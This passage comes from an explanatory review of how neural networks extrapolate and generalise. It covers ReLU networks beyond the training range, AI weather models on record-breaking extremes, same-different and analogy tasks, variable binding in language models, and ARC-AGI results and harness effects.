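| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Their results for new names and numbers only weakly support this. There were only 100 original problems, so o1-preview's drop amounts to about three questions, and GPT-4o's score hardly dropped. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops would not be significant under a different statistical test, which other researchers had argued for.

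*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-evaluated 20 of the open models, accounting for the dependence between the 50 versions of each problem. Only eight showed a significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and correcting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

They then varied the prompt format to look for the causes of the remaining drops. One model seemed to have trouble tracking which value belonged to which object, and another mainly struggled with arithmetic. Only two seemed to rely purely on patterns learned in training. All 20 models came from the original study and had under 30 billion weights, so the re-evaluation is weak evidence about current ones.

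The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops, and Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine them. Word problems in training text usually include only the numbers needed for the answer. A model that had learned this pattern would tend to use the five small kiwis in its calculation. The reasoning models' scores fell less than most, but o1-preview still lost about 15 points when the extra clause was added.

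### Would a good reasoner do the same?

Sensitivity to frequency is arguably not a defect. Someone reading smudged handwriting is right to prefer common words, and a decoder that sometimes misreads letters will make fewer mistakes overall if it prefers likely sentences. People are also better at what they have practised, and find it harder, for instance, to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards.

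This is a fair defence of part of the cipher result, since a model that is unsure what a message says is sensible to lean towards a likely sentence. But the cipher fully determines the message, and o1-preview still got more than half of the least likely sentences wrong, even though it could work through them letter by letter. A preference for likely sentences also can't explain why rot-2 is harder than rot-13, because the hidden sentence can be the same in both. The decoding itself must be less reliable for rot-2, the rarer shift.

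It is less clear how models compare with people. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people could adapt to altered rules given enough time, even if they did worse under time pressure. When they gave GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition in each base, which might count as extra time, the gap narrowed but remained large in bases 9, 11 and 16.

The objection is weakest against the reversal curse. Backward recall is harder for people too, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one they found. Suppose a good probabilistic reasoner learned that Daphne Barrington directed a film. Asked who directed it, they would consider her at least slightly more likely than a random person, but the fine-tuned models assigned her name no higher probability than a random name.

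A newer design could test the objection more directly. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) asks a model which shift produced a cipher text, using texts that give no meaningful evidence for any particular shift, so the answers should reflect the model's prior preference. Guessing rot-13 is reasonable for such texts, but it would be a mistake if the text made sense only under a different shift.

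## Can networks continue a proportion or trend beyond the range they were trained on?

A quantity larger than any in training never appeared there, so the frequency effects seen in language models can't determine a network's answer to it. The answer depends on how the network's learned function continues beyond the training range. For the five springs, copying the nearest case gave 10 N at a stretch of 10 cm, and proportion gave 20 N. How a network extrapolates depends largely on the units it is built from.

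### Straight pieces

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With a single input, its graph is a flat line and a sloping line that meet at a kink, and the graph of a network of these units is made of connected straight pieces. Extra layers can add kinks, but only finitely many, so the graph is a straight line beyond the last kink.

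Suppose a ReLU network learns y = x² from examples with x between −2 and 2.

1. Training places the kinks so that the straight pieces follow the curve closely inside this range.
2. The slope of x² is 2x, so an ideal fit reaches the edge at x = 2 with a height of 4 and a slope of 4.
3. No example beyond the edge gives the network a reason to bend again, so it continues along 4 + 4(x − 2).
4. At x = 10 it predicts 36, but the true value is 100.

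Copying the nearest training case would give 4, so this network does not generalise by resemblance. It continues only the trend at the edge of its training range. A coarser fit whose last piece joins the points on the curve at 1.5 and 2 does slightly worse, because that piece has a slope of 3.5 and the prediction is 32.

More examples from the same range improve the fit only within that range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² between −3 and 3 using networks with twelve ReLU units. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 150 cut the error inside the range about eightfold, mostly because the networks' kinks were better placed.

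Networks with other units fail differently. Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, and in the same paper a sigmoid network flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, is common in transformers. A single GELU unit goes flat on one side, but fitting a symmetric curve usually takes units facing both ways, and the trained network kept growing on both sides, roughly in a straight line. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000.

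### When the straight line is correct

If the true relation is a proportion, a network should continue it in a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out when a ReLU network will find the right line. They proved that a very wide two-layer network straightens quickly along any direction from the origin, whereas having finitely many linear pieces guarantees only that a network straightens eventually. In their experiments, ordinary networks straightened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

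The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, which for a ReLU network doesn't fall to zero as inputs get farther apart. Such a network can therefore be a kernel predictor and still continue a trend.

The theorem applies when the true output is a weighted sum of the inputs and the training distribution covers a connected region that every direction from the origin passes through, such as a cube around the origin. As the number of examples grows, the network's predictions then converge to the true function at every input, however far it is from the training data. In a simpler version with d inputs, 2d examples are enough if one lies along each of d perpendicular directions and one lies opposite each of these.

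The directions covered by the training data matter even when a network has only one input. The functions x and |x| are equal for all positive numbers, and a ReLU network can represent either one exactly, so training data with only positive inputs doesn't determine the network's output on negative ones. In the experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs took only one sign in training or when one input never varied.

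The five springs don't meet this condition because nobody compressed them, so the theorem doesn't cover them, although continuing the last piece would still give about 20 N at 10 cm. If stiffness were a second input, it would stay constant in training, which is one of the cases where the errors were large. Xu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts cause trouble for a similar reason. If camels appear only in deserts, the training set has no examples in the direction of a camel on grass.

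### Building in the bend

Xu and colleagues also wanted to explain why some networks do extrapolate on nonlinear tasks. A graph neural network takes a set of points joined by links and repeatedly updates each point using its neighbours. A small learned network processes each neighbour, and a fixed operation, usually a sum, combines the results.

In a shortest-route problem, a town might be reached through either of two neighbouring towns. One is 3 km from the start and 4 km from the destination, and the other is 5 km from the start and 1 km from the destination. The routes are 7 km and 6 km long, so the answer is 6 km. If the network's fixed operation is "take the minimum", the learned part only has to add two numbers, which a ReLU network can keep doing correctly for numbers of any size. If the fixed operation is a sum, the learned part must imitate taking the minimum, and its imitation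 breaks down outside the training range.

The experiments supported this account. Networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated well to graphs of unfamiliar sizes, structures and distances, while those with a sum did not. The choice mattered much less inside the training range, so ordinary test scores would not show which design could extrapolate. The training graphs also had to be varied, and errors rose when those graphs had very few or very many links.

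Researchers can instead compute the nonlinear part of a relationship in advance and give it to the network as an input. To predict how bodies move under gravity, they gave the network, for each pair of bodies, the other body's mass times its displacement, divided by the cube of the distance. The network could in principle have computed this from the masses and positions it already had. With this input, it only had to learn a sum, and its predictions for unfamiliar masses and distances improved.

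### Drift towards a constant

Networks with many inputs often behave differently. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as images or texts became less like the training data, the outputs often moved towards one fixed answer. This answer was close to the single output that would give the lowest training loss if the network ignored its input. For squared error, that output is the average of the training answers, which would be 6 N for the five springs. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

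Kang and colleagues saw the pattern on eight datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers. They explain it roughly as follows:

- Each layer multiplies the incoming signal by its weights and adds its biases. After training, the weights respond mainly to the few directions in which signals from training inputs lie.
- The signal from an unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so it shrinks from layer to layer.
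- The biases do not depend on the input. As the signal fades they determine the output, and in trained networks they turn out to produce something close to the best constant.

Some of the networks also predicted their own uncertainty, and these estimates rose, as they should if the outputs were moving towards the best constant rather than simply shrinking. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial examples.

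This result and the straight-line result mostly concern different changes to the input, so they conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues moved inputs further along a direction, as when every number in the input doubles. In a ReLU network without biases, this doubles the output, so it can't make the signal fade. Kang and colleagues rotated digits, added noise or replaced photographs with sketches, which changes the pattern of the pixels but keeps their values within the usual limits.

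Rocha and colleagues expect runaway predictions mainly from networks with few inputs, an unbounded numerical output and no normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. So a network predicting a spring's force is more likely to continue in a straight line, while one given an unfamiliar kind of photograph is more likely to drift. Outputting probabilities does not by itself prevent runaway behaviour, since ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from the data.

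Drift towards the best constant prediction can be useful if that constant leads to a safe answer. In one experiment, a network earned 1 point for naming the right class out of ten, lost 4 for naming a wrong one, and got 0 for declining to answer. The average reward for naming any given class was −3.5. As the images got noisier, a network trained to predict rewards drifted towards these averages and declined more often. An ordinary classifier could not decline, so it kept naming classes.

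### Waves

Neither a straight line nor a constant can continue a wave. Suppose a ReLU network learns the sine curve over one full period, from 0 to 2π. The curve ends at height 0 with a slope of 1, so an ideal fit continues upwards in a straight line and reaches about 6.3 one period later. The true value there is 0, and a sine never exceeds 1.

*Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proposes a unit called Snake, which computes x + sin²(x), with an adjustable factor for the frequency. Building in a wave helps less than building in a minimum did, because training still has to find the right frequency. According to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), earlier work had shown that a Snake network could approximately learn the amplitude of a wave whose frequency was known in advance. But in the 2022 paper's experiments, Snake networks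 often drifted to the highest frequency available. When the frequency was trainable, they failed to learn even the Snake function itself.

Being able to represent a repeating pattern is also not enough for a network to continue it beyond the training range. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network can exactly represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, since a sawtooth is made of straight pieces. If its training data cover only three teeth, it will not produce the other 47.

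### Record-breaking weather

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, while physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Those equations don't change when the weather breaks a historical record, so record-breaking weather is a natural test of extrapolation. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

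They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They then looked at forecasts for the times in 2018 and 2020 when temperatures or winds broke these records. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can account for many of them.

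Across all weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On record-breaking events, HRES did better at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead or less. The AI models underestimated how hot, cold or windy the records were, and their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues liken this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in training. A hard cap would produce this linear pattern. If the old record is 40°C and a model never predicts above it, its forecast is 1°C too low on a 41°C day and 4°C too low on a 44°C day.

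But a perfect forecast of the average could produce the same line. Suppose the temperature in a certain weather situation averages 41°C and varies by a few degrees. A model trained to minimise squared error should forecast 41°C every time. If we then look only at days that reached 43°C, the forecast looks 2°C too low, and on days that reached 44°C it looks 3°C too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Beyond the record* that the growing shortfall alone does not reveal a limit on extrapolation.

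HRES has an advantage in this comparison because it is a single simulation, not an average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of simulations started from slightly different conditions. During heat records, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the ensemble average more than 80% of the time and had a much smaller error. Both forecasts come from physics simulations, so averaging can make forecasts of records too low without any failure to extrapolate.

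Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They also compared GraphCast with HRES using only the cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. They expected newer AI models that forecast a range of outcomes to have similar trouble, because those models learn from the same historical data.

The newer models have done better, at least on heat. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on weather from 2022. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. The typical error of the ensemble average on these records was 2.8–4.1°C for ECMWF and 1.4–2.9°C for the AI models. A standard statistical correction reduced the share that ECMWF missed in this way to 9–16%, so much of that gap came from a correctable bias. Even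 then, the AI models had better overall scores for extremes.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year. These beat the ECMWF ensemble on heat and cold records in almost every comparison, but the results for wind were mixed. The results are less reassuring for the most extreme heat, the 28 cases that exceeded the old record by more than twice the usual year-to-year variation. At two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better than ECMWF at this level, but mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. Its error on the 28 cases was 18% larger than ECMWF's.

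Rankings also depend on which record of past weather the forecasts are compared with. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 record-breaking cases and ECMWF's own analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues found that the AI models did clearly better when judged against ECMWF's analysis, but that results were mixed against ERA5. The AI models also did better against weather station measurements, though by a smaller margin than against ECMWF's analysis. These findings cast doubt on the soft cap as a general account of AI forecasts, although Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

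### New here, familiar elsewhere

A weather model that predicts a local record may not be extrapolating, because it learns from the whole globe. The heat that broke London's record in July 2022 would have been unremarkable in Baghdad. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because the storm resembled past extremes in other regions.

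Removing extremes from the training data gives a stricter test. In 2025, Sun and colleagues retrained FourCastNet, another AI weather model, on data without category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, then tested it on category 5 storms, the strongest class. It could not forecast them accurately. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there, which it must have gained from strong storms in other basins. It apparently generalised more easily from strong storms in one basin to those in another than from weak storms to strong ones.

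Two other cyclone results are encouraging but don't directly address storm strength. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) reports that a model trained only on storms in the western Pacific worked well in five other basins. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 cyclones and found that two operational AI models had a larger relative advantage over the ECMWF ensemble near cyclones than across the globe as a whole. The training data presumably included storms as strong as most of these.

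### What the designer has to know

Several remedies change what the network has to learn, so that a straight line or a constant becomes the correct continuation. Taking logarithms is the simplest. If y = x², then log y = 2 log x, a straight line with slope 2. A ReLU network trained on the logarithms of positive inputs and outputs can continue this line and predict 100 at x = 10.

Taking the wrong logarithm makes the prediction much worse. If the designer believes that y grows exponentially and takes the logarithm of y alone, the curve to fit is 2 log x, whose slope at x = 2 is 1. Continuing that slope to x = 10 multiplies the last value, 4, by e⁸, giving a prediction of about 12,000. The table compares ideal fits to x² when the training range ends at x = 2.

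| What the designer builds in | Prediction at x = 10 | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | Nothing about the curve |
| Equal outputs for x and −x | 36 | The curve is symmetric |
| Logarithm of the output only | About 12,000 | Growth is exponential, which is false here |
| Logarithms of input and output | 100 | The output is a power of the input |
| A unit that squares its input | 100 | The curve is quadratic |

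The symmetry is true but doesn't help the network extrapolate to inputs of larger magnitude. It only guarantees that the prediction at −10 equals the one at 10, however far both are from the data. Rocha and colleagues make the same point about networks with built-in symmetries in general, which are exact for the changes the symmetry covers and extrapolate for all others as they would without it. Xu and colleagues found that the squaring unit worked in a two-layer network but not in a four-layer one, where repeated squaring produces higher powers.

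Units of measurement can help in a similar way. The distance d that an object falls in time t, divided by gravity times t², is a number without units, and in a vacuum it is always one half. A network that learns to predict this ratio from falls of up to two seconds only has to learn a constant, so it will also be right about a fall of ten seconds. But the designer has to know every quantity that affects the fall. In air, for example, the ratio depends on the object's size, shape and weight.

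Equation-learning programs require less from the designer, who supplies a list of operations and a preference for short formulas, but not the formula itself. The program searches through combinations of those operations for a short formula that fits the data. With multiplication on the list, it could find x × x and predict 100. For the five springs, the preference for short formulas would lead it to choose 2x over the longer formula that also passes through all five points.

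For weather, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data or combining learned parts with physical equations. Training on simulated record heat would mean the network no longer had to extrapolate to predict it. The simulator would still have to extrapolate, however, and its forecasts of unprecedented heat are only as good as the physics people have put into it.

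## Can networks apply sameness and analogy to things they have not met?

A network that was not trained on a made-up word such as "wo" has no trend to continue, because the word does not lie beyond the end of any range. People can still see that "wo fe wo" begins and ends with the same word, since this relation does not depend on which words are used.

Sameness between parts of an input differs from similarity to past examples, and the two can conflict. Suppose a learner has to sort three-word strings into the patterns ABA, as in "ga ti ga", and ABB, as in "ga ti ti". Those strings share their first two words but have different patterns, while "wo fe wo" has the same pattern as "ga ti ga" but none of its words. A learner that compared strings word by word would group "ga ti ga" with "ga ti ti" and have no basis for classifying "wo fe wo".

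In 1999 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants strings of words that followed one pattern, then strings of new words that followed either that pattern or a different one. Overall, the infants paid more attention to the unfamiliar pattern. A neural network trained on the same strings did not generalise the pattern to new words, and Marcus had already argued that such failures follow from how networks learn.

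### Marcus's copying task

In Marcus's simplest example, from 1998, the learner has to copy five-digit binary numbers. All the training numbers are even, so they end in 0, and all the test numbers are odd. People usually copy the odd numbers without difficulty. An ordinary network with one input unit and one output unit per digit usually fails, for the following reason:

1. The last input is 0 in every training example. Each weight changes in proportion to the error times its input, so the weights leaving that unit keep their random starting values.
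2. An odd number activates the unit for the first time, and the unit adds these random values to the outputs.

The last output unit has a separate problem: its correct value was 0 throughout training, so "always give 0" fits the training data perfectly. Training on more even numbers would not fix either problem. Marcus called this limitation training independence, because what the network learns about one unit doesn't carry over to another. He thought people avoid it by learning a rule with a variable, "the output is x, whatever x is".

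### Sharing the weights

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, replied that the argument applies only if each unit has its own weights. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to copy a digit at the four positions that vary, it also learns to copy one at the fifth. In their experiment, an ordinary network and a convolutional one both copied every even number correctly. On odd numbers, the ordinary network scored 12% and the convolutional one 100%, averaged over 100 training runs.

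They also used shared weights to solve the ABA task. For each of the 12 words in the vocabulary, the network received three numbers recording where in the string the word occurred. In "wo fe wo", the numbers for "wo" are 1, 0, 1. In "wo fe fe", the numbers for "fe" are 0, 1, 1. The network needed only one detector for 101, which indicates ABA, and another for 011, which indicates ABB. It applied the same detectors to every word, so it didn't matter that "wo" never occurred in training. The network classified all four new strings correctly, while a version without shared weights scored 45%, roughly chance. The test was small, but the mechanism would almost certainly work on more strings.

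Mitchell and Bowers had to work out in advance which changes shouldn't affect each task, and design the networks to ignore them. They accept that shared weights and rules with variables are two ways to implement the same requirement. Their result refutes the claim that networks can't generalise to unseen features, but it doesn't show that a network would discover sameness from examples.

A different encoding also avoids Marcus's argument, which depends on a unit being inactive throughout training. If every item is a list of many non-zero numbers, a new item uses units whose weights have already been trained. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite experiments in which ordinary networks with such inputs generalised sameness to new items. They also give a hand-built network in which one ReLU unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes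 x₂ − x₁. Both units output 0 exactly when the two numbers are equal, whether or not those numbers appeared in any training set.

### Same or different in pictures

The convolutional layers in image classifiers share weights across positions, which helps a network recognise a shape wherever it appears but doesn't make it compare two shapes. According to *Same or Different?*, an article in Nautilus, Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre trained convolutional networks in 2018 to tell whether two irregular outlines were identical. The networks reached up to 75% accuracy on new images of the same kind, but accuracy fell when the shapes were larger or farther apart. Christina Funke and Judy Borowski raised accuracy above 90% in 2020 with a 50-layer network, but they tested it only on images from the original set.

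Puebla and Bowers then tested whether deeper networks had learned the relation. Thickening the shapes' outlines from one pixel to two often cut a network's accuracy from nearly perfect to barely above chance. Thicker outlines don't change whether two shapes match, so the networks must have relied on how the training images looked. Neither training on a wide variety of images nor adding a second task that involved a relation reliably prevented the failure.

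Later experiments with other training methods had better results. In 2023 Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues reported that some pretrained vision transformers, after fine-tuning on same-different judgements, could make those judgements almost perfectly on unfamiliar kinds of image. Fine-tuning on abstract shapes without colour or texture worked best. In 2024 Michael Lepori and colleagues found that earlier layers of such transformers extracted the features of each object and later layers compared the objects.

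Pretraining may have helped by giving the models distinct features for almost any shape, so that the test images were less new to them than to a network trained from scratch. But Max Gupta and colleagues reported in 2025 that convolutional designs that failed after conventional training could also succeed after meta-learning, which trains a network across many small tasks so that it can adapt to another. Puebla had told Nautilus that convolutional networks were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves, while Funke had warned against concluding that they could not learn the concept. The later results support Funke and suggest that the earlier failures came largely from the training.

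### Arithmetic with word vectors

An analogy applies sameness to relations instead of items. "Man is to king as woman is to queen" means that the same relation holds in both pairs. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google found that simple arithmetic could complete many such analogies. They used word2vec, a small network that learns an embedding, or vector, for each word by predicting which words occur near it. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a point close to "queen". If the match were exact, the step from "man" to "king" would have the same length and direction as the step from "woman" to "queen", and the four words would form a parallelogram.

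Co-occurrence statistics can explain why. Training brings the dot product of a word's vector and a context word's vector close to a logarithm, apart from a constant. The logarithm is of how many times more often the two words occur together than they would by chance. Subtracting two words cancels the constant and the context word's overall frequency:

(king − man) · c ≈ log [p(c | king) / p(c | man)]

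Here c is the vector of a context word, and p(c | king) is the probability of finding that word near "king". Suppose "throne" is 40 times as common near "king" as near "man", and also 40 times as common near "queen" as near "woman". If the two ratios match for every other context word as well, the steps "king − man" and "queen − woman" have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors cover all directions, the two steps must then be equal, which makes the analogy a proportion between word frequencies.

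Real ratios match only roughly, and in 2019 Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales derived the resulting errors. They used the idea that "king" together with "woman" should predict about the same surrounding words as "queen" together with "man". In 2025 Dhruva Karkada and colleagues found an exact solution for the training of a close approximation to word2vec, which let them calculate the final vectors from co-occurrence statistics and the training settings. The model learned one independent direction at a time, and the strongest directions corresponded to topics. Their theory also describes how the directions that support analogies emerge during training.

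Neither explanation involves the network representing "same relation" as such, and the method has several weaknesses:

- A word that never occurred in training has no trained vector, so the arithmetic can't extend an analogy to a new item.
- No single step can represent a relation that runs both ways. "Hot is to cold as cold is to what?" should give "hot", but the parallelogram gives 2 × cold − hot, which equals "hot" only if the two words have the same vector.
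- The usual scoring method doesn't allow any of the three question words as an answer. Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that without this restriction the closest word is often one of the three, so ordinary similarity between words accounts for part of the success.
- Results vary by relation. Anna Gladkova and colleagues found in 2016 that word vectors handled inflections, such as singular and plural, much better than relations such as synonymy.

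### Holding an item in a role

Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, but a pattern such as ABA needs temporary assignments of items to roles. In "wo fe wo", "wo" fills role A, and in the next string "li" may fill it. Variable binding means holding an arbitrary item in a role, so that a rule such as "finish with A" applies to any item. A network with a separate unit for every pairing of item and role has Marcus's problem again, because the units for a new item have not been trained.

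Attention can avoid this, since a transformer can find a position in the text by its role and copy whatever token is there. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found evidence of binding using prompts that stated where different people lived. The models seemed to add matching vectors to a name and its country, which worked like a shared label. When the researchers swapped the labels inside a model, its answers about who lived where changed to match.

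Taylor Webb and colleagues proposed a way to build such abstraction into a network, which they called the relational bottleneck:

1. An encoder turns each item into a list of numbers.
2. The network compares every pair of items, for example with a dot product.
3. Later layers receive only the results of the comparisons.

For "wo fe wo", the later layers receive the information that the first and third items match and the other pairs don't. They receive essentially the same information for "li na li", so they can't treat the two strings differently. In a 2021 experiment with a related design, Webb, Ishan Sinha and Jonathan Cohen used only a handful of 100 characters for training. Their network learned relations such as ABA and was almost perfect on the remaining characters, while standard designs generalised poorly.

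Like attention, step 2 measures similarity between items in one input, not similarity to training cases. The bottleneck has two drawbacks. The later layers can't answer a question that depends on which items are involved unless the designer provides that information another way. The network will also treat two unfamiliar items as the same if the encoder produces nearly the same numbers for them.

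### Symbol-like steps in language models

In 2025 Yukang Yang, Webb and colleagues looked for variable binding in large language models that nobody had designed for it. They gave the models prompts with several examples of a pattern such as ABA, each with different, arbitrary tokens, followed by an unfinished example. They describe three stages of processing, each carried out by a group of attention heads (separate units within an attention layer):

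1. In early layers, heads compare the tokens with one another and represent each by its role, A or B.
2. In middle layers, heads continue the sequence of roles, so that A, B is followed by A.
3. In later layers, heads retrieve the token that holds the predicted role in the current example, and the model outputs it.

To test the account, Yang and colleagues copied the activity of particular heads from one prompt into another where the tokens had different roles, and checked whether the output changed as predicted. They also disabled the heads, which hurt performance. So these models appear to have learned something close to a rule with variables through ordinary training. Yang and colleagues think the reasoning depends on symbol-like mechanisms, which is relevant to Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma about whether networks can be systematic without implementing symbols. But the patterns they tested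 were short and used few roles, and a model with this mechanism may not rely on it for other tasks.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a harder task, hierarchical equality. The learner sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, matches the relation within the second. The answer is "yes" for a pair of squares and a pair of circles, and also when the objects differ within each pair. It is "no" when the objects match in only one pair. People and chimpanzees can learn this task, but other primates and pigeons have not been shown to.

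One possible algorithm has three steps. Let B₁ be 1 if the first pair is equal and 0 otherwise, let B₂ be the same for the second pair, and answer "yes" if B₁ = B₂. A network that generalises to new objects might do this or something quite different. An interchange intervention can help to decide:

1. Run the network on two squares and two circles. Both pairs are equal, so the answer is "yes".
2. Run it on an input whose first pair is a triangle and a star, and record the internal activity that supposedly holds B₁.
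3. Put this recorded activity into the first run. B₁ should now be 0 while B₂ is still 1, so the answer should change to "no".

If the network's answers follow the algorithm across many such swaps, Geiger and colleagues call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of internal changes. In earlier experiments, no group of individual units could serve as B₁, but the researchers found directions that could when they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer. The network had apparently learned to represent "these two are the same" in a form spread over many units.

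The strength of this evidence depends on which changes of coordinates a researcher allows. Denis Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that if these can be arbitrarily complicated, nearly any network, even one that can't do the task, can be matched to nearly any algorithm. A rotation is much more restricted, so the match on hierarchical equality is harder to dismiss.

### Letter strings in a different alphabet

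Most of the argument about analogy in language models has concerned their behaviour, especially on the letter-string puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter popularised in the 1980s. For example, if "a b c" changes to "a b d", what should "i j k" change to? The usual answer is "i j l", since the last letter moves on by one.

Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on most of a set of analogy tests that included these puzzles. One objection was that the model had been trained on many alphabetical sequences and perhaps on similar puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell therefore changed the alphabet in 2024. If "l" and "t" swap places, the answer to the puzzle becomes "i j t", but a model that relies on the familiar order will still output "i j l". They printed the altered alphabets in the prompts and also tried alphabets made of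 symbols. People's accuracy stayed high, but the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that these models have trouble counting through an unfamiliar list, which is different from being unable to see the analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people. This is a reasonable defence of the model's grasp of the rule, because the code can't supply a rule the model hasn't found. But Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet, so unfamiliarity with the list doesn't fully explain the models' failures.

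The two sides are partly measuring different things. Solving the puzzle requires finding the relation, "move the last letter on by one", and then applying it in an unfamiliar letter order. The models in this dispute could apparently find the relation more reliably than they could apply it. There was a similar gap on the familiar tasks with altered rules, and there too, how often the usual version appears in training text probably contributed.

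### ARC-AGI scores

These models are now old. The best-known current test of abstract rules is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with one grid from before a change and one from after it. The solver must find the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to recolour the largest shape, whatever shape that is.

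ARC Prize, which runs the tests, tried every ARC-AGI-2 task on members of the public. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten people attempted each task and at least two without special training solved it, though not necessarily the same people each time. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which strictly limits computing power, scored 24%. By November 2026, commercial models without that limit scored above 90%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

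ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. When it launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Scores since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize uses two:

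- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's own company designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | ARC-AGI-3, harness not stated |
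|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 92.5% | 7.8% | – | – |
| GPT-6 (September 2026) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 93.8% | – | – | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 94.2% | – | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 95.8% | – | – | 100% |

The November scores probably come from provider-specific harnesses, because the same list gives GPT-6 99.95%, which matches its Provider Adapter result. Comparing them with the Standard scores would be a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison of this kind, between 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6 model that ARC Prize tested, and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

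The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at the maximum setting. Much of this difference therefore seems to reflect how well the model can reuse earlier work, rather than whether it can find a rule at all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had made a similar case in July 2026. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

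With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. In the Standard harness, it tended to write compact notes that tied labels to objects, positions and controls. Both findings count against the idea that it succeeded by trying moves at random. The notes look like written variable binding, although they don't show how the network chose its moves.

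High scores on unpublished puzzles make it hard to argue that current models only copy answers they have seen, but we can't tell from the scores which relation a model used. The puzzles may also be less novel than they seem, since a model can train on public ARC tasks and on others built from the same ideas. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers in a grid to the correct ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

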